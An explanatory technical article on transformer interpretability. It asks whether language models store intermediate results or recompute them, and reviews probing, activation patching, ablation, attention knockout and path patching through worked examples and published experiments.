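# Stored intermediate results and recomputation in transformer reasoning

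## What does it mean for a model to store a result or work it out again?

Large language models are neural networks, nearly all of a type called the transformer, that continue a text one small piece at a time. To continue it correctly, a model often needs a fact that the text implies but does not state. For example, if a story opens with "Ana lives in Lyon", answering a question two pages later about Ana's country depends on inferring that she lives in France. The model can store this result by deriving "France" while it processes the word "Lyon", keeping it in its internal state, and reading it when the question comes. It can also recompute the result by deriving the country from "Lyon" only when it answers.

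The model answers "France" whether it reuses a stored result or works the country out again, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the output alone. Editing the model's internal state can reveal the difference. An engineer who finds "France" there and overwrites it with "Spain" expects the answer to become "Spain", but this will happen only if the model reads the country from that place. Methods that monitor a model by reading its internal states, or correct it by editing them, depend on the same assumption.

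### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a pair of additions to every token's vector. The attention block brings in information from other positions. It contains several attention heads, and each head weighs the current token and the earlier ones, then copies over a transformed mixture of their vectors. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position by itself. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$:

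$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention block's contribution, which depends on the vectors $x^{\ell-1}$ at positions 1 to $i$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the feed-forward block's contribution. The running sum at each position is called its residual stream. "Reading" means taking input from this sum, and "writing" means adding to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

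The equation implies that information moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. It also implies that each layer takes its input from the layer below, so it cannot use results computed in higher layers.

"Memory" in such a system can refer to the weights or the activations. The weights are numbers that training fixed and that stay the same for every text. They encode the fact that Lyon is a French city. The activations are the vectors of one particular run. They encode the result that Ana's country is France, which disappears when the run ends. Storing and recomputing both use the fact about Lyon in the weights. They differ in where and when the lookup happens, and in whether later computation relies on an existing result.

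### Ana's country by two routes

In a hypothetical model with 32 layers that stores the result, feed-forward blocks in layers 3 to 8 respond to "Lyon" by adding a component that stands for "France" to the residual stream at that token. The vector there now represents both the city and the country. Much later, the text reaches "Ana's country is". At "is", an attention head in layer 18 attends to "Lyon" and copies over the stored state, which is the "France" component. The remaining layers turn it into the output.

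In the recomputing version, an attention head copies the city to the last token by layer 12, and a feed-forward block in layer 16 at that token turns "Lyon" into "France". This path from input to answer is a direct route because it doesn't depend on a country stored at the "Lyon" token.

Researchers have found both storage and recomputation in real models. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers). They decoded the vector at the subject's last token into its 50 highest-scoring words. In the intermediate and upper layers, close to half of those words were related to the subject, and the early feed-forward blocks had added most of them. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads in the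 upper layers then extracted the right attribute for the last token. This is an example of storage, though the model stores many attributes and any one question needs only one of them.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a lookup at the last token. When GPT2-Medium had to name the capital of Poland, the state there represented "Poland" at layer 18, and the feed-forward block of layer 19 turned it into "Warsaw". Adding that block's output to a nonsense text ending in "China" pushed "Beijing" up the ranking, though the capital-city update put the right city first in 21.3% of cases. When the prompt already contained the answer, removing a set of feed-forward blocks did comparatively little damage, because attention could copy the answer. Neither study compared a stored value with a direct route on the same prompt,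 so together they show that transformers can do both kinds of work but provide little evidence about which one a given model will use.

A toy task in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) illustrates the difference between storing and recomputing. A two-layer transformer received a stream of random numbers and, at some positions, had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers. It could compute $\sin(10x)$ in layer 1 as each number arrived and add the ten stored results in layer 2, or it could leave layer 1 unused and compute all ten sines and their sum in layer 2. With ordinary training, the network appeared to store the sines, since each position's state after layer 1 correlated with $\sin(10x)$ for that position's number. Its error was between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. Wu and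 colleagues then changed the training so that errors at later positions could not influence the computation at earlier ones, and the error rose to between 0.97 and 1.26. The network could in principle still have recomputed the sines in layer 2, but this was too much computation for a single layer.

The same study found far less of this preparation in GPT-2 on ordinary text. Computation at later tokens mostly used information that had also helped predict the immediate next word. A state therefore counts as stored because later computation uses it, whether or not it was produced for that purpose.

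### Probes, patches, ablations and knockouts

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a value from a model's internal state. If it correctly predicts the country from the vector at "Lyon" over many examples, the country can be read from that vector, but this does not show that the model uses it. A probe can also fail to detect a value that is present. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a probe recovered a number copied from the question only 59% of the time.

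Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run to test how the output changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching a feed-forward output from "Paris is in" into the run for "Rome is in" changes the prediction from Italy to France. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching a clean state into a corrupted run and restoring the behavior shows that the state was sufficient to restore it, while disrupting the behavior by patching a corrupted state into a clean run shows that the original state was necessary.

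Patching can also show whether a value was computed at a position or copied there. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested this in a Llama model doing sums with weekdays, where the answer appears at the last token at layer 18. Patching a state from "two days after Monday" into the run for "five days after Thursday" made the model output Saturday, which is two days after Thursday. The patch had therefore carried over only the number two, and the model did the addition afterwards.

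Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average or a sample from other inputs. The results need careful interpretation because zeroing can push a model into states it never normally enters, and later components sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

Geva and colleagues coined the term "attention knockout" for blocking chosen positions from attending to others in chosen layers. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Doing the same in the lower layers had much less effect, so information moves from the subject tokens to the last token mainly in the middle-to-upper layers.

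### The layer constraint

A later token can use a stored result only in layers above the one that produced it. Suppose the model works out "France" at the token "Lyon" only in layer 20. Attention in layer 21 reads layer 20's output, so layer 21 is the first layer where a later token can retrieve the country. If the model looks up capitals in layers 5 to 15, it cannot use the stored "France" in that lookup to answer a question about the capital of Ana's country. This is true even if the model processed "Lyon" hundreds of words earlier, because layer 10 at the later token reads layer 9's output at "Lyon", which does not yet contain the country.

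The model could have a second copy of the lookup above layer 21, or it could derive the country again by some earlier path. It could also write "France" as text. The new token then enters at the first layer, so every layer can use it. This is one reason a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer, can help.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this constraint in six LLaMA and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers. Their questions had two steps, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated middle item. They inserted internal vectors into a second prompt that led the model to describe them in words. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed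 despite knowing both facts separately. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

Back-patching is better evidence. It copies a state from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same token and lets the model run on, so the late result passes through layers it had missed. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. A question counted as repaired if any one pair of layers worked, so these figures reflect the best choice of layers, made with knowledge of the correct answer. Still, the missing knowledge was in the network, and for many questions the obstacle was the layer at which the intermediate result appeared.

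Recomputing a result at the last token is also limited by depth. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "The capital of France is". In the early and middle layers, replacing the state at "France" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer to Tokyo. Such replacements worked 90% to 100% of the time, compared with about 2.4% for replacing the state at the last token. The pattern reversed in late layers. In Llama-3-8B, the reversal came at layers 20 to 22 of 32, which leaves roughly ten layers for any computation at the last token that depends on the entity.

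Later tokens also seem to reuse little of what higher layers compute. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier tokens of math problems and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect, except for a few layers at the very top. This suggests that later tokens can build on a result only if it forms in the lower half, but the main analysis used ten problems, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

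The first layer where a result can be read still does not reliably show when the model computed it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that shallower layers handle earlier steps and deeper layers handle later ones. On four-step questions in Llama 3, however, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the final answer was readable at the last token in earlier layers than the first middle entity was at the subject. A layer cannot use a result that has not been computed yet, so either the decoding method missed the middle entity when it first appeared, or the model did not use that state to reach the answer.

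### Why the software cache does not settle the question

The KV cache, where transformer software saves the keys and values used in attention, is easy to confuse with the stored states discussed here. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and uses the match to weight the values it collects from them. Earlier vectors cannot depend on later tokens, so their keys and values never change as the text grows. The software therefore computes them once for the whole prompt, in a phase called prefill, and then adds one token's keys and values to the cache at each step of generation, as *TokenGate* (2026) explains.

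Whether a model has this cache does not determine whether it stores a result or recomputes it, as *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Keys and values are fixed transformations of the residual stream, so they can be rebuilt from it. In layers with ordinary full attention, the rebuilt copies matched the cached ones exactly. Six models, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, also generated 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, reprocessing the entire text at every step. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

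In Ana's case, the network can still store a result when the cache is off. The software then processes "Lyon" again at each step. If the network has learned to write "France" at that token, it does so each time, and the later layers read it as before. A network that has learned to derive the country at the last token does so even when the cache is on. "Recomputation" here means something the network has learned to do, regardless of what the software saves.

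Qasim and colleagues saw no difference over 30 tokens, but they tested only one prompt, using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) appears to contradict this result. In 16-bit arithmetic, LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B wrote different text with and without the cache in every one of 31,500 paired runs on math problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, no tokens changed over 600 examples per model. The two procedures add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the output when rounding is coarse. Qasim and colleagues also used a 16-bit format, so how soon the rounding affects the text depends on the set-up. The rounding effect is a good reason to use high precision when comparing such runs, but it is not evidence of a second memory.

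The equivalence also depends on the text staying the same after the cache is computed. If someone changes "Lyon" to "Madrid" and keeps the old entries for the tokens after it, those entries can hold results that no longer follow from the text.

### Four cases to separate

For any intermediate value, a researcher has to determine which of four situations applies. The test in the right-hand column assumes an ideal tool that replaces the country at "Lyon" without changing the city.

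| Case | What the model does | Result of replacing "France" with "Spain" at "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Written and used | Forms "France" at "Lyon"; the answer depends on it | The answer becomes Spain |
| Written and unused | Forms "France" at "Lyon"; the answer comes from the city by another path | The answer stays France |
| Never written | Keeps only the city at "Lyon"; derives the country later | There is no stored country to replace |
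| Written alongside a working direct route | Forms "France" at "Lyon" and can also derive it later | The answer may change, become less certain or stay the same |

A model can store information that has little effect on its output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that reads from the internal states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true, and found that much of what the probe relied on had little influence on the model's answers. They split the internal states into simpler components and ablated some of them. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time. The figure was 6% for components that mattered only to the probe and 1% for components chosen at random.

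It is hard to show that a large model never stored a result, since a poor probe may miss one that is there. The altered toy network of Wu and colleagues comes close to a clear case, because its training did not reward computing the sines in advance, and its internal correlations resembled a crude version of the recomputing program.

In practice, the results are hardest to interpret when the model can also get the answer directly from the city. If the answer stays "France" after the replacement, the model may never have used the stored country, or it may use it in normal runs and fall back on the city when the two disagree. Real patches also seldom isolate the country. Replacing the whole vector at "Lyon" with the one from "Ana lives in Madrid" changes the city too, so the answer would be "Spain" whether the model used the stored country or worked it out again.

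## Why does a readable value not prove that the model uses it?

To find out whether a model has worked out Ana's country, researchers usually begin with a probe. They run the model on a few thousand texts with known answers, save the vector at one position and layer from each run, and train the probe on those vectors while keeping the model's weights fixed. Most probes are linear. They give each country $c$ a score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector $h$ plus a constant, and pick the country with the highest score. A probe's accuracy is the share of correct predictions on texts it was not trained on.

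A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Always guessing the most common country may score well, and Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. On ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also learned the random labels with 92.8% accuracy, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on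 the random labels, for a selectivity of 26 points, so its result is much better evidence about ELMo.

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the value, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and its score measures only what can be decoded from the vector.

People often conclude that a model computed a value because a probe can read it, or that it didn't because a probe can't. Yu (2024) drew both conclusions in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*. Yu gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chains of small sums such as "E=8; D=E-5; C=D+2", asked for the final value without written steps, and probed the last token of the prompt. The model answered 65.2% of the five-step problems correctly, but the middle values were hardly readable, and Yu concluded that the model hardly calculated them. That may be right, but the model could have held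 them at earlier tokens, or in a form that a probe trained on 1,600 examples misses. In a Mistral model trained to work without written steps, the middle values became readable one after another in successive layers, which Yu took to show that this model had calculated them. That may also be right, but the probe did not test whether the model's answer depended on those values.

### Readable but unused

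Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense never varied, so it was useless for this task. A probe still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Most of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When networks of the same kind started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to about 61%, compared with 50% for chance.

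Transformers can contain readable values that they can do without. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on nested brackets such as "([{}])", where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions the probe used did not lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking one attention link in the second layer, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. Further interventions on the attention queries and keys suggested that depth does help steer this attention, so the ablation shows only that the model can manage without those directions in the residual stream.

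A model can answer wrongly even when a probe can read the correct value from its activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the trials that the model answered wrongly.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a 12-layer image transformer trained to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from a single object's vector with over 90% accuracy, but patching that vector did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet moving one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

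### Present but unreadable

A probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty never exceeded 75% accuracy. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabeled the squares as "mine", "yours" or empty relative to the player to move, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. The model also used this encoding. When they shifted the model's internal state along the probe's directions to flip a square, the predicted moves matched the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the shift.

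Researchers still take a failed probe to mean that the information is absent. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) reports probing a model converted to a compressed format for the answers to multiple-choice questions. Probe accuracy was 26.19%, where chance is 25%, compared with 43.76% on the original model's states. The paper concluded that the information was "substantially absent" after conversion. The probe had passed a check on artificial states that either contained the answer in plain linear form or lacked it altogether, but that check doesn't show whether the probe would miss a faint signal.

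*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* shows how much a probe can miss, using a value that requires no computation: a digit copied from the question. The study took 77 math word problems and made ten versions of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. Prompts that differ in a single token are called minimal pairs. Any difference between their later states must come from that token. For question $q$ and digit $d$, the study subtracted the average over the ten versions from the state at the last prompt token:

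$$\tilde h_{q,d} = h_{q,d} - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d'=0}^{9} h_{q,d'}$$

This removes everything the ten versions share. A probe trained on what remained from some questions could then read the digit in others. A standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, mostly could not, even with far more training questions. Chance accuracy is 0.10 throughout. Two of the four models, both called Ouro, are looped transformers, which run the same layers several times.

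| Model | Minimal pairs | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe with many more questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

The digit is hard to read because changing it shifts the state only slightly, while changing the question shifts the state much more along the same directions. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers vary, a standard probe read both numbers at 0.96 to 1.00. The minimal-pair method needs all ten versions of a question, so it can show that a digit is present but cannot decode the digit from a new prompt.

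The same experiments also weaken the evidence from successful probes. The study added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 red benches, and minimal pairs recovered both the number (0.96 to 1.00) and the color (0.99 to 1.00) at the last prompt token of Ouro-1.4B. Changing the irrelevant number altered the first token of the answer in at most 2.6% of cases. If that position holds information about every input, a probe that appears to read $a+b$ may be combining separate information about $a$ and $b$.

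### Telling a computed value from its inputs

To rule this out, the study's protocol starts with problems in which two numbers vary together while everything else stays fixed. For example, Maya has $a$ stickers, receives $b$ more and uses $c$. The answer is $a+b-c$, and the model never writes $a+b$.

If a state holds only a code for $a$ added to a code for $b$, a linear probe can give each possible answer only a score of the form $u(a)+v(b)$. The study measures how well such scores can predict, for example, the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 5, by training the same probe directly on the two digits. The resulting accuracy is the **copy ceiling**, and only accuracy above it counts. Without this correction, a probe's accuracy could be mistaken for evidence that the state contains a sum when it contains only $a$ and $b$.

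Accuracy above the ceiling shows that the state combines the two numbers, but a generic mixture of $a$ and $b$ can make both $a+b$ and $a-b$ readable. The study therefore uses an operation swap, pairing each problem with a twin in which someone takes $b$ stickers from Maya instead of giving them to her. If the model has computed the intermediate value, the sum should be easier to read than the difference in the original problem, and the reverse should hold in the twin.

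At first, the study compared how accurately probes read the sum and the difference of two digits. It tested this method on Qwen2.5-7B one token before the model wrote a computed value, where the value certainly mattered, but the method failed to detect it. Probes read the sum, the difference and four random functions of the two digits there with accuracies of 0.99 to 1.00, so accuracy could not distinguish the right value from the others.

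The replacement scores variance instead. It first removes the part of the state that copies of the inputs can explain, and the answer where that could confuse the result. It then measures how much of the remaining variance each candidate explains. Let $S^{+}$ be a candidate's share on addition problems and $S^{-}$ its share on subtraction problems:

$$D_{+}=S^{+}_{a+b}-S^{+}_{a-b},\qquad D_{-}=S^{-}_{a-b}-S^{-}_{a+b}$$

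$$I=\frac{D_{+}+D_{-}}{2},\qquad N=\frac{S^{+}_{a+b}+S^{-}_{a-b}}{2}$$

A fixed preference for sums raises $D_{+}$ and lowers $D_{-}$ equally, so it cancels in $I$. In Ouro-1.4B, just before the last digit of the answer, the sum explained 0.006 of the remaining variance on addition problems and the difference explained 0.004. On subtraction problems, the sum explained 0.001 and the difference 0.008. These values give $D_{+}=0.002$, $D_{-}=0.007$, $I=0.0045$ and $N=0.007$, so $I/N$ is about 0.64, or 0.63 when calculated from the unrounded values.

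To decide how large $I/N$ must be, the study built 420 sets of artificial states that contained copies of the inputs and a generic mixture of them, but no separate code for the computed value. The highest ratio among them was 0.19, which the study multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to get a threshold of 0.30. The accuracy-based swap had instead used a threshold picked by judgment, 0.05 for $I$, but artificial mixtures on the sticker problems reached 0.14, close to Ouro's 0.157.

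The new score passed two fresh controls, with ratios of 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Mistral-7B, and gave no false positives on 420 new artificial sets. The Mistral control replaced one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had answered too few problems correctly to count. This replacement was made after the first results were seen, but the score had already been fixed.

The last step, the clamp, tests whether the model uses the candidate value. It finds the directions in which the state varies with that value, replaces the state's component along them with the component from a partner problem, and checks whether the output changes to match. These directions can overlap with those of a copied input $b$. The clamp could then change the output by changing the copy, even if the model never stored a sum, just as replacing the whole vector at "Lyon" changes Ana's city along with her country. The protocol therefore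 removes the copy's directions first.

The correction made a large difference when the study re-tested a claim about chains of thought in Qwen2.5-7B. The clamp changed an intermediate result in 30% of pairs when the overlap was left in place, and in 2% when the copy was projected out.

The clamp worked in cases where the model was known to use the value. One token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote a computed value, the clamp made it write the partner's value in 61% of pairs, while a random clamp never did. The clamp also passed a control on two-step factual questions. In five small transformers trained to use an unwritten value eight tokens later, it succeeded 60 to 98 percentage points more often than a random clamp. In these small models, the operation swap was positive at every position where the value was present, including positions where nothing used it. It was also positive in one of 270 artificial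 sets. A positive swap is therefore evidence that the value is present, and only the clamp tests whether the model uses it.

A negative clamp result can also mislead, because removing the copy can remove much of the value too. In one small model, a value appeared unused under the corrected clamp, although the uncorrected clamp changed the answer in 97% of pairs. Whether Ouro uses $a+b$ remains open. Clamping it changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random clamp. The swap result for Ouro is also ambiguous. Because $a+b$ equals the answer plus $c$, the model might have formed the answer another way and mixed in a copy of $c$.

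### Finding a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task with an explicit formula, so that the candidate intermediate values were known in advance. They trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. Position $D=0$ is the rightmost digit, and the answer is

$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

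The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod $B$" means the remainder after division by $B$. For $N=255$ and $B=16$, the steps are:

| $D$ | $B^D$ | $N/B^D$ | Rounded down | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

The networks answered 99.83% of held-out problems correctly, and probes seemed to find the formula's steps inside them. These probes predicted numbers, so their score was $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variation that the probe accounts for. At the token that gives $D$, which comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt, probes read $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with 0.96. Predicting the quotient directly from the three input numbers gave only 0.50. These scores suggest that the networks compute the quotient at the $D$ token and pass it on, although some of these quantities were nearly as readable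 in the same networks before any training.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the $D$ token with what they would have read in another problem, the donor, and left everything else unchanged. For example, the answer to the problem $N=255$, $B=16$, $D=1$ is 15. Changing only $N$ to 100 gives a donor with a quotient of 6.25, so the answer should become 6 if the output positions take the quotient from the $D$ token. But donors that differed only in $N$ or only in $B$ never changed the answer. With donors that differed only in $D$, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore reading the requested position from the $D$ token and ignoring the quotient there.

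The timing also fits this account. Blocking the output positions from attending to the $D$ token in the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking the same attention in the first two layers cut it to 73.08%. A search for the attention links that matter found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions by largely separate routes, and the network combines them there. With only about a fifth of the candidate links, the networks still answered 93.40% of problems correctly, although other sets of links might work equally well.

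Darade and Thorat did not reverse-engineer the computation at the output positions, so the networks may still compute a quotient there. If the networks do, they recompute it from $N$, $B$ and $D$ without using the quotient that the probe found at the $D$ token.

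## Which interventions can tell a stored value from another route?

Darade and Thorat replaced the stored quotient to test whether it mattered. Other interventions remove a state, block the attention that would carry it, or alter it for only one later component. These interventions test different things, and choosing the wrong one can make a stored state the model uses look unused, or make a trivial one look important.

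### What each intervention tests

Ablation tests whether a model answers worse without a component, which can happen even if the component holds nothing about the question at hand. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found such a case in Qwen3-0.6B, which had to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero at the last token cut the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. But giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions barely changed the preference, because those values hardly vary between questions. The model depended on a nearly constant signal, and nothing suggested that the signal concerned a particular capital.

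Activation patching tests whether the model uses the content of a stored value. If it does, replacing the value should produce the answer that follows from the new one, and any other change may just be damage. Yavuz also used two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* whose unstated middle item is Simba and whose answer is Scar. Patching 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba". The same method made the model start its answer with the middle item in 9 of 11 such questions. However, patching the neurons from an unrelated two-step question also cut the preference for the right answer by about 85%, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the middle item.

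Attention knockout tests a path between positions by setting chosen attention scores to minus infinity, which gives those connections a weight of zero (*Direct or Mediated?*, 2026). *VLA-Trace* (2026) recommends blocking a window of neighboring layers, because information can get around a single blocked layer. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds control runs that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. A knockout does not show what traveled along the path. In Ana's case, the storing and recomputing versions both move information from "Lyon" to "is", so blocking that connection in every layer breaks both. Blocking it only around layer 18 breaks just the storing version, which reads "France" there. The recomputing version still works because it has already copied the city by layer 12. A researcher would have to know those layers in advance.

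Path patching tests a chain of components by changing the input to only one later component, whereas an ordinary patch can affect all of them. In the procedure from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), researchers replace one attention head's output and hold the other heads at their original values. They record what a chosen later component computes, then insert only that result into a new run on the original text. This can show whether a state reaches the answer through the later component or directly, with the later component only boosting or dampening the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

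The table applies the four interventions to Ana's country, again assuming an ideal tool that leaves the city alone.

| Intervention | Stored state only | Direct route only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation: zero the "France" component | The answer fails | No change | Little or no change if the direct route is enough |
| Patching: replace "France" with "Spain" | Spain | France | Spain, France or a less certain answer |
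| Knockout: block "is" from attending to "Lyon" around layer 18 | The answer fails | No change | Little or no change if the direct route is enough |
| Path patching: send "Spain" only into the layer-18 head | Spain | France | Spain, France or a less certain answer |

Changing one component at a time also leaves open how components combine. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A that feeds a later component B. As a simple example, let their outputs be $a$ and $b$, both zero on the original text, and let B normally copy A, so that $b=a$. Here are two candidate formulas for the model's output:

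$$y_1 = b \qquad\qquad y_2 = b + a(b-a)$$

Patching A to 1 makes B recompute to 1, and both formulas give 1. Patching B to 1 leaves $a$ at 0, and both formulas again give 1. The formulas disagree only when an intervention changes A and also controls B. For example, with $a=1$ and $b=0$, the first gives 0 and the second gives −1.

Kadu and colleagues ran the missing interventions on a well-studied pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of that effect's typical size, so single patches were reliable for this pair. Kadu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

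### Forwarding an answer or working it out

A patch can change the answer exactly as predicted without showing which part of the network computed it. Suppose a network has to answer "Where is the football?" from a text in which Jeff has the football, Jeff is in the room and Bill is in the hospital. One part of the network passes information to a second part, which gives the answer. The information may identify who has the football, in which case the second part looks up where that person is. Or the first part may have already computed the location, and the second part only passes it on.

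A standard patch takes the message from a second text, the donor, that differs in one fact. Here, the donor says that Bill has the football, and he is still in the hospital. Patching in the donor's message changes the answer from "room" to "hospital". The message could have contained "hospital", or it could have contained "Bill" and the receiver looked up his location. The patch can't distinguish these explanations because it can only produce the original answer or the donor's, and both explanations predict the donor's.

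He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, solve this by also changing Bill's location in the donor text, to the kitchen. There are now three possible answers:

| What the receiver does with the donor's message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room, as in the original text |
| Relays the donor's answer | Kitchen |
| Combines the donor's holder, Bill, with its own facts about locations | Hospital |

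The hybrid answer, "hospital", is wrong for both texts, because Jeff has the football in the first and Bill is in the kitchen in the second. The receiver can reach it only by combining information from both texts.

He and Wu ran this test on AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters. Unlike an ordinary transformer, its design follows global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. One module reads only the facts about who holds each object, another only those about where each person is, and two more read no facts. The modules can exchange information only through a shared workspace, which they update in four rounds for every token of the answer. Training used only the final answers, so the model had to learn what to send.

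Four trained versions answered 98% of new questions that needed both kinds of fact. Without any intervention, they gave the hybrid answer in 0.4% of 2,048 test cases. When He and Wu replaced one message with the donor's, they gave the hybrid answer in 97.2% of cases, the donor's answer in 1.0% and the original answer in 0.7%. The receiving module therefore used the message to work out the answer from its own facts.

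He and Wu also checked the test on small networks in which they had fixed where the computation happened. In two of these, the part that produced the answer received only the incoming message, so the sender had to work out the place. In two others, the sender passed on information about the person and the receiver looked up the place. All four networks answered every question correctly with the channel on and did badly with it off. The transplanted message always produced the donor's answer in the first pair and the hybrid answer in the second.

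Training can also lead to relaying in AFGW itself. He and Wu trained two versions whose sending module could read all the facts, and scrambled the receiver's facts while training one of them. Both versions answered at least 510 of 512 new questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. A standard patch moved both to the donor's answer in all 512 cases. On the three-answer test, however, the version trained on scrambled facts gave the donor's answer in all 512 cases, while the other always gave the hybrid answer. Scrambling the receiver's facts in only a quarter of the training examples still made four further models relay in most cases.

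The remaining outcome, an ignored message, occurred in a related design where one module read all the facts. Substituting donor messages in all four rounds changed none of the 2,048 answers.

### Restoring and installing the query

The hybrid answers show that the receiver used the message, but not how. The message could change the query, the vector the receiver uses to search its own facts, or enter the receiver's internal state directly. He and Wu separated these possibilities with two more interventions. In the first, they kept the donor's message, which names Bill, but restored the query the receiver had used for Jeff. In the second, they kept the original message, which names Jeff, but installed the query that the donor's message had produced. The table shows how often the four AFGW models gave the hybrid answer.

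| | Original query (Jeff) | Donor-induced query (Bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0.4% | 97.2% (install) |
| Donor's message | 0.4% (restore) | 97.2% |

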